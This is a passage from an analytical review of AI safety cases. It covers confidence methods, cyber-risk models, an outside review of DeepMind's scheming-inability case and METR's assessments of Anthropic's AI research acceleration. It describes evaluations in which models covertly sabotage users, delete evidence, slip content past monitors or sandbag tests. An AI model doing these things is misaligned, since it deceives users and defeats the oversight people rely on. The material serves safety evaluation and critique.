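Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, use strength-of-knowledge ratings instead. They object that a formula for combining numbers leaves out how strong the knowledge behind each number is. In their method, assessors mark a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, or if they can safely treat it as an assumption because someone can enforce or monitor it. Otherwise they mark it "uncertain". If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the supporting evidence.

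One of their criteria for strong knowledge is that the evidence comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest or has been verified by an independent party. A developer's tests of its own model would fail this criterion until an independent party had verified them. In the seven-day argument, doubt about whether the company would shut the model down would make the main claim uncertain.

This avoids false precision, but it is as strict as the 2009 rule for strength of knowledge. A single unresolved doubt makes the main claim uncertain, and the result does not show which doubt matters most. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument with unresolved doubts. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

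### From a benchmark score to a damage estimate

All the methods described so far calculate how confident a reader should be in an argument. A risk model instead estimates the harm itself, such as the expected cost of cyberattacks in a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) gives a general procedure for building such models. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

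One way to model risk starts with a scenario, such as a criminal group holding a small company's data to ransom. Modellers break the scenario into the number of groups, the number of attacks each group makes, the steps an attack needs, and the damage if it succeeds. They use past incidents and expert review to estimate each of these for a world without useful AI. They then choose a benchmark to represent the AI model's ability, ask experts how that ability would change each figure, and combine the answers.

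One of their benchmarks, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Given a puzzle, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve it and all the easier ones but usually fails on harder ones. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using this model would break into a company's network. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. After a group discussion, they can revise their answers.

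Suppose a new model can solve a certain puzzle, and an expert thinks this would raise the chance of a break-in from 40% to 60% (the figures are invented).

| | Without AI | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of breaking in | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the rest of the attack succeeds | 25% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
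| Expected damage each year | $100 million | $150 million |

If the expert put the chance of breaking in at 45% to 75%, the yearly damage would be between about $113 million and $188 million. In a real model, the other figures would have ranges too, so a computer repeats the calculation many times, each time picking one expert at random and drawing every figure from that expert's ranges. The resulting spread of damage estimates reflects both how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree.

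### Doubts outside the range

Those ranges leave out several important doubts, most of which Murray and colleagues acknowledge:

- The model may be more capable than its score suggests, because evaluators tested it badly or because it was sandbagging.
- The benchmark may be a poor proxy. Neither of the two benchmarks they used tests social engineering, for example, although some of the attacks depend on it.
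- Attackers may find a route that the scenario does not include.
- More groups may launch attacks if success becomes more likely, but the calculation treats the two as unrelated.
- A few attacks may be enormously expensive. The experts give ranges for average damage, which can understate the total if rare disasters account for much of it.

The first of these may be the most serious. If there were a 10% chance that the AI model in the example was hiding abilities that would raise the damage to $400 million, the expected damage would be $175 million instead of $150 million. The same hidden abilities would make the estimates from all nine cyber models too low, so adding more scenarios would not cancel the error. Murray and colleagues expect that this doubt would "dominate any other parameter" if they included it explicitly.

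Some assumptions would instead overstate the risk from a well-protected system. The models assume that criminals can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, whether by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a system with public weights.

The benchmarks also become less useful as AI improves. Two models released in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 20% and 60% on Cybench. Once models can solve every puzzle, a more capable model gets the same score and therefore the same risk estimate.

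Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attacks, than over probabilities, and they disagreed more as the puzzles got harder. Language models acting as experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but they predicted a lower total risk and were less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. A developer that replaced its human panel with language models could therefore get a lower, more precise risk estimate without learning anything new.

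Murray and colleagues argue that ranges and simulation let a developer make broad claims with high confidence, such as being 90% sure that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. That 90% holds only if the model's structure is right and the experts have interpreted the benchmark scores correctly. In the companion report, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of 2025. This result is more useful than any of the dollar amounts, though all nine models share the same weaknesses.

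### Whether the exercise was worth more than the number

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce a credible figure for confidence, but concluded that the attempt can improve a safety case. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are better for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe.

Their own example gives this some support. They considered two defeaters: that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, and that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. They also judged that the first would take less effort to investigate, so a team should start there. The ranking depends on made-up inputs, but a team could vary them to see whether the order changes. That is much easier than defending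 17% as a true level of confidence.

But much of the improvement came from steps that don't require estimating probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had to write down the side-claim about delays to make the logic work, and they could have found both defeaters without estimating how likely either was. Even the 99.3% result, probably the most important in the trial, needed only arithmetic and a count of the components. They didn't compare their work with a version that left out the probabilities, so the trial can't show how much the probabilities added.

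Numerical estimates have the advantage of being easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues propose recording their predictions before new experiments on how much AI helps attackers, then comparing them with the results. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens, although other tools that criminals gain in the meantime could also affect the number of attacks.

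They have also run a small test of whether reviewers notice bad figures. They secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check all 12. The expert objected to all three. A larger version could settle some of the argument about safety cases. Researchers could plant errors in several cases, have some teams calculate confidence and others only list assumptions and defeaters, and count how many errors each group found.

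## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the argument step by step and graded the evidence behind it.

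The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents. Barrett had also worked on the 2025 attempt to calculate confidence in a cyber safety case, and Bloomfield co-developed Assurance 2.0, the method both teams used.

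### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's argument starts from the premise that a scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of its own circumstances that the model can use to pursue its goals. DeepMind then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of them. With H for severe harm through scheming, S for enough stealth and A for enough awareness, the argument is:

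- If H, then S and A.
- Either not S, or not A.
- Therefore not H.

DeepMind set the bar for awareness at "basic" and the bar for stealth at the level of the best humans. It reasoned that companies' existing code review and monitoring stop all but the most skilled employees from doing serious damage, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but it also relies on control, because it assumes that oversight is in place.

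The argument holds if the model lacks either enough stealth or enough awareness, which gives DeepMind some room for error. If a reader is 80% confident of each claim and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 96%. But both depend on the same kind of test, so in the worst case the chance is only 80%.

The reviewers also doubt that scheming needs both abilities. A stealthy model with no awareness might find all the information it needs in its instructions, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and the reader's confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind argue for this stronger claim. The either/or version is still logically valid, so their recommendation depends on whether one ability is enough for scheming.

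DeepMind labelled the evidence that scheming needs awareness as "expert consensus" and cited a 2022 essay by Cotra and a paper by Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers found that these works support the weaker claim that deliberate scheming needs some awareness. Neither establishes that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

### What the tests measured

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In a stealth test, the model has an ordinary task and a secret one that it must complete without getting caught. In "cover your tracks", for example, it works as a personal assistant and secretly has to make the user miss a meeting. It must read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it, and then remove the evidence from a log. People who tried this always managed the first three steps and often remembered to edit the log. The models read the email and sometimes deleted it,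 but almost never replied to it or edited the log.

A model passed a stealth test if it beat a standard set by the top half of the people who tried it. The most capable models passed two of the five stealth tests. One of these was "decision sabotage", in which the model nudges a person into the wrong hiring decision. According to the reviewers, models swayed the decision undetected 35–56% of the time.

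The reviewers think only two of the five stealth tests provide much evidence for DeepMind's claim: "cover your tracks" and one in which the model must slip forbidden content past an automated monitor. A model could fail the longest test, on strategic rule-breaking, simply because it plans badly. Success at decision sabotage may have more to do with persuasion than stealth, but any evidence it does provide weighs against DeepMind's claim.

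The awareness tests check whether a model notices a limit and changes its own setup to remove it, for instance by raising a cap on the length of its output. The most capable models passed two of the 11 tests. The reviewers found that nine of the tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to edit a configuration file to finish its task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. DeepMind's account of awareness includes knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking new information, but the tests mostly cover only using the facts. Most also take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use.

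A model can also fail an awareness test because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. It might notice the limit and choose to leave it alone, which would often be right in ordinary use.

### How the reviewers weighed the results

For each claim C and set of test results E, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

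P(E|C) / P(E|not C).

The odds of the claim after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails a set of stealth tests 95% of the time if it lacks the skill they require and 20% if it has that skill. The ratio is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. After a failure, a reader who started at even odds should be about 83% sure that the model lacks the skill.

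The broader claim is that the model would not be stealthy enough in real use, where it has tools, memory and more chances to act. A model that would be stealthy enough there might still fail these tests 60% of the time, because the tests don't give it those advantages. The ratio is then 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and the same reader should be only 61% sure. The same test result is therefore much weaker evidence for the broader claim, which is the one that matters to safety.

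The reviewers graded proxy validity (whether the tests capture the ability), benchmark performance (whether the model did badly on the tests) and transfer (whether the results show that the model lacks the ability in real deployment).

| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer | Weak | Weak |

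So the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the tested abilities in deployment. To raise the grades for transfer, DeepMind would have to test the model with the tools, memory and permissions it has in real use.

The scale ran from "strong confirmation" through "mixed or neutral" to "disconfirmation". The reviewers avoided numbers partly because anyone's estimate of P(E|not C) would be highly subjective. The tests also overlap, so a calculated total can be badly wrong. If each of the 11 awareness tests had a ratio of 1.5 and all were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹¹, or about 86, which is strong evidence. If they amounted to only three distinct tests, it would be 1.5³, or about 3.4.

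Words avoid this false precision, but they are harder to check. The reviewers do not define where "weak" ends and "moderate" begins, so another team could agree with all their reasoning and still choose a different grade. A rough range for each ratio, such as "between 1 and 3", would have shown how much they thought the evidence should change a reader's mind.

### Can people under ordinary oversight cause severe harm?

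The bar for stealth depends on DeepMind's claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with human employees. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

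DeepMind had not set a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet that definition, but the CrowdStrike outage probably does. The reviewers put its losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more, although the article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its headline.

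Both incidents were accidents, so their relevance depends on whether DeepMind's claim covers harm that doesn't involve scheming. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood DeepMind to mean that this held whether or not the model was scheming, because oversight would prevent the harm either way. The CrowdStrike incident is a direct counterexample to that view of oversight.

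Most of DeepMind's paper, however, is about scheming, and the two accidents are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. They show that one change, approved in the ordinary way, can do enormous damage. A saboteur who disguised such a change as a mistake would have to fool the company only once, and would not need to stay hidden afterwards. But software companies make vast numbers of changes and very few end in disaster, so the two accidents don't show that a saboteur would have a good chance of getting such a change past review.

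An AI model might have better odds than a person because it can try more often. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting past review, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A human employee would probably lose their job long before the hundredth attempt, but people might mistake a model's failed attempts for ordinary bugs.

The reviewers mention a more relevant case, Société Générale, only in passing. In 2008, the French bank lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that a trader had deliberately hidden. Because the trader hid them under ordinary oversight, this case is much closer to scheming, although it leaves open whether the trader was unusually good at hiding. DeepMind's "cannot" is therefore too strong, but none of these cases shows how much stealth a saboteur needs.

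### Doubts that DeepMind had already listed

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and note that DeepMind had already raised ten of them. DeepMind had warned that AI models may act faster than people can respond, get more chances to do harm, or have some other superhuman skill that lets them do harm without much stealth. It had also warned that, to save money, companies may oversee AI less strictly than they oversee staff, that few people had taken the tests for comparison, and that the tests might not resemble real sabotage.

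DeepMind had also acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform, or behave differently because it recognises a test. The reviewers object that DeepMind did nothing to rule this out. This is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, since a model with enough awareness to recognise the test is also most able to fail it on purpose. But the reviewers also list the "absence of a proof" among the case's faults, and nobody can provide such a proof. Further training to draw out hidden abilities, which Clymer and colleagues suggest, would have been useful evidence even though it couldn't prove that the model wasn't underperforming.

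DeepMind and the reviewers disagree mainly about what follows from these doubts. DeepMind called them important but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not explain how large the remaining risk was or why it was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, a case with unresolved defeaters is incomplete, and the reviewers did not calculate a confidence level for DeepMind's case.

The reviewers add, among other points, that the awareness tests overlap with each other and that DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, without the tools and memory it would have in use. These two points seem more useful than a longer list of general worries, because DeepMind could fix both problems by designing better tests.

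### A research paper judged as a deployment case

The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy a dangerous system, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case. But in September 2025, after the model's release, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting a risk. DeepMind had also limited the case to the model's immediate successors over four months, so it had expired well before the review appeared.

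Some of the criticism is unfair to DeepMind's paper. The reviewers write that for systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, and no research paper on a new kind of test could come close. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests.

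But Google has kept using the tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the claim that severe harm requires basic awareness and top human-level stealth. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of 11 awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (The report's text mentions five stealth tests, without explaining the difference.) Google again did not link the results to explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

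That changed in April 2026, when Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches that level, Google must assess the remaining risk before any external or high-risk internal deployment. Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable. If Google uses similar tests to decide whether a model has reached this level, the weak connection between the tests and real deployment will matter much more than it did in 2025.

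A safety case based on inability also leaves out whether a model is inclined to scheme. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models a chance to misbehave during coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when their instructions encouraged independent action or included a hidden goal. Because the setting was real, these results should transfer better than those of the 2025 tests. But they concern the models' inclinations, so they can't replace evidence about what the models are able to do.

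### Whether the weighing helped

Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence. They found the process valuable because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but said its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers only if time permits. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after trying to calculate confidence in the cyber case.

The review can't show how much the weighing added, because each team member had first read the case alone and noted any doubts, and many of the later findings were already in those notes. The more experienced members had noted more of them. The team never fully analyzed some early doubts, such as the objection that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. But this method requires going through the awareness tests individually, and a reader who didn't do that would probably not notice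 that nine of the 11 shared one problem.

The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe. They recommend this approach because developers tend to look for evidence that supports their own conclusions. It is a good way to find faults, but it may produce harsher grades. The reviewers do not report how often the two people who weighed the evidence agreed, and nobody outside the team repeated the exercise. The grades would be more convincing if a second team had reached the same ones without trying to show that the system was unsafe.

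### Evidence from the whole of development

Feakins and colleagues object to relying on late testing in AI safety cases generally, so better tests would not satisfy them. They do not discuss DeepMind's scheming case. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design. They keep a log of hazards, record what they did to remove or reduce each one, and name someone who is responsible for accepting the risk that remains. They keep updating the case until the system goes out of use.

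Their alternative safety case for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, would need evidence from development, deployment and afterwards. A developer would report how the finished model behaved and also explain which training choices made deception less likely. DeepMind's case has almost nothing of this kind. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar objection, and add that developers' inability arguments depend on the model lacking abilities, such as planning and situational awareness, that developers are working to improve.

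Evidence from development would make the case less dependent on a single kind of test, but it would have a transfer problem too. Aircraft engineers understand how a design choice affects the chance of a crash far better than anyone understands how a training choice affects the chance of scheming. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, as an example of reducing a risk. They describe it as an implicit argument that a training method can cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures also come from tests, so it is unclear how far they apply in real use.

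### Testing the people who decide

A company's leaders might approve a model without understanding why the evidence for its safety is weak. Barrett, Bloomfield and four others address this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026. They worry that executives have less and less time to study safety cases, and that AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands them.

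They propose that whoever makes the decision should write a "personal understanding statement" covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company is considering that decision instead of another. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. For example, the decision-maker might have to defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written.

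Decision-makers can rely on an expert for the parts they don't understand if they give a good reason for trusting that person. They also list those parts and say whether the decision depends on them. An executive could approve DeepMind's case without knowing how each stealth test works, but would need to know that the tests provide little evidence about a model with tools and memory.

Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on an imaginary robot manufacturer that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. They had hoped to use DeepMind's scheming case as a ready-made part of their own, but could not because it relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. The manufacturer also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The team designed its own controls instead, and changed the decision from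 whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on those controls.

The team devised tests of understanding for the manufacturer's decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet. Writing the tests made the team notice gaps in its own understanding. It is unclear who would have the authority to fail a chief executive, or whether people who pass would make better decisions. One way to investigate the second question would be to give executives DeepMind's case without the review and see how many notice that most of the awareness tests are about editing a configuration file.

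## Capability assessments: has AI begun to automate AI research?

AI developers watch for signs that their models can do AI research, because such a model could help build its successors and leave people less time to find and fix dangers in them. In February 2026, Anthropic rated this risk as very low. By November, it had announced that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up. Its evidence over that period included a small staff survey, tests that had become too easy for its models, and forecasts that were not public.

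### What the threshold means

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this was ambiguous. When Anthropic clarified the definition in April, it acknowledged that the phrase could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers.

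*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple model to show why the two readings are far apart. AI models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose these normally contribute equally to progress, at 0.5 each. To double total progress without faster growth in computing power, methods would have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Better methods require computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

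If researchers were twice as productive, methods would improve about 1.41 times as fast. Total progress would then be 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.41), or about 1.2 times the old rate. So someone who read the threshold as a statement about productivity would have concluded it had been met when progress was only 20% faster than before.

Version 3.4, in force since July, defines a doubling as a year in which capabilities advance as far as they would in two years at the baseline pace, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For the threshold to be met, it must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. A model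 that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

The new wording is better, but the definition changed between Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports, which makes them harder to compare. The new wording also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it "observes or expects" the doubling, and the company later relied on expectation.

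### February: a survey of 16 people

An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure gains in capability. A saturated evaluation is of little use for an inability argument, which depends on the model failing.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached this point by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The key question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it met the threshold.

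METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes the survey of 16 employees behind Anthropic's result. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The employees could all have chosen it while privately putting the chance at 40%, which would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic originally counted this person as a "no", which METR called a significant issue. The other 15 all gave final answers below 50%.

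METR saw only summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the conversations could not correct answers that understated it. Staff also read at the start of the questionnaire that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

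Improving the survey would have taken very little effort. METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents, and either a "<1%" option or a space to write in any percentage.

It also objected to the argument itself, because a model that cannot completely replace researchers could still speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Even a perfect survey about drop-in replacements would have missed this possibility.

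METR graded each of Anthropic's claims separately on whether the reasoning was rigorous, whether the information was adequate, and whether METR agreed. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind the claim that the risk was very low, but agreed with the claim, mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in months of public use there had been no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. Risk scientists ask for this kind of separation, which here lets a reader see that the claim is probably right but that Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish it.

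Anthropic also stated its claim more strongly in its summary table than in the detailed section. In the table, it rated the risk "very low" and described the model as "far from" able to automate research. In the detailed section, it described the model as "not at (or very close to)" that point and the risk as "low for the time being". The survey gives some support to the weaker wording but almost none to "far from".

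### August: less than a factor of two

The most natural way to check the February answer was to give the models harder tasks, but by August those tasks were running out. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR judged that the model probably still could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended task.

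For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests of its own. An outside evaluator that relies this much on the developer's information, however careful its work, is less independent than one with a test that the model fails.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research "low". A commentary with the same title, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as unchanged but less confident, because the best task-based tests had saturated. However, the rating had risen from "very low" in February's summary table. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. In the public version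 of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of "less than a factor of 2".

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

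"Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, and readers had no way to tell which was meant. Writing "about 2, and possibly more" would have let readers know that the company might already be past its threshold, without disclosing any secret method.

### METR's reviews in November

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Models can cross the threshold while the risk is still low, because it is meant to give warning before the danger is high.

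The same day, METR published a broader assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and held around 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

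The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one.

| How METR measured the speed-up since October 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. It doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval, 1.5 to 2.8, would think a speed-up of 1.1 very unlikely.

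The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its recent pace look faster. Its policy partly guards against this by requiring a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress. A speed-up of 1.9 over an ordinary period could be smaller when measured against that one. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People outside the company can't plot those models themselves.

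METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That fits Cotra's rough calculation surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if an experiment takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days, it may still have to wait for computing power.

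Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. In Aven's notation, METR could publish the probability, P(A), but not most of the background knowledge behind it, K. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But outsiders could then have debated those interpretations instead of having to decide how far to trust METR.

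METR worded the finding cautiously, but AP (2026) soon dropped that caution, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner argues, both statements can be true. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that METR could not describe in public.

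### The survey and a time horizon in NUSAP form

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of many software tasks, run a model on them, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The staff survey concerns the same model, so NUSAP can be used to compare the two results fairly.

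| Part | Staff survey | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 15 | 12 |
| Unit | Staff, out of 16, who after follow-up saw less than a 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Hours of expert work in software tasks that Opus 4.6 completes half the time |
| Spread | 11 to 15 (first answers, final answers) | 5.3 to 66 |
| Assessment | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Pedigree | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 1 |

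The pedigree scores use the Dutch matrix for emissions data and are only illustrative. Neither METR nor Anthropic produced them, and no panel of experts has discussed them. Each figure is scored as evidence of how close the model was to automating AI research when the figure first appeared.

| Criterion | Staff survey | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2: opinions about a model should vary with what it can do | 2: skill at software tends to rise with skill at research, but is not the same thing |
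| Empirical basis | 1: the answers are educated guesses | 3: METR ran the model on real tasks, though on few long ones |
| Method | 1: a new questionnaire with leading wording and selective follow-up | 3: a published method, among the best in a young field |
| Validation | 0: nobody had compared the answers with the model's performance in the job | 1: the figure agrees only loosely with what AI agents have built in practice |

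A critic could fairly lower the survey's proxy score to 1, which would reduce its assessment from 0.25 to 0.19. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed that it had made them 20% faster. If people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, their opinion of a model may be only loosely related to its ability.

The 3 for empirical basis is the time horizon score most open to dispute. The set contained only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For the long tasks, METR had often guessed the human times instead of measuring them. A 3 is reasonable for a model with a one-hour horizon, where there are many tasks with measured human times, but at 12 hours a 2 would be just as defensible. A 2 would lower the assessment to 0.5.

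Neither change affects which figure is stronger. The time horizon scores at least as high as the survey on every criterion, so the ranking doesn't depend on averaging the scores or on how far apart the steps are.

The stronger figure still could not support the claim Anthropic needed to make. To argue that a model cannot do something, a developer needs an upper limit, and here the upper limit was 66 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work. The survey looks more precise, with a spread of only four people, because the answer "less than 50%" hides the real uncertainty. Printing the two entries side by side in a risk report would have made it difficult to base the case on the survey.

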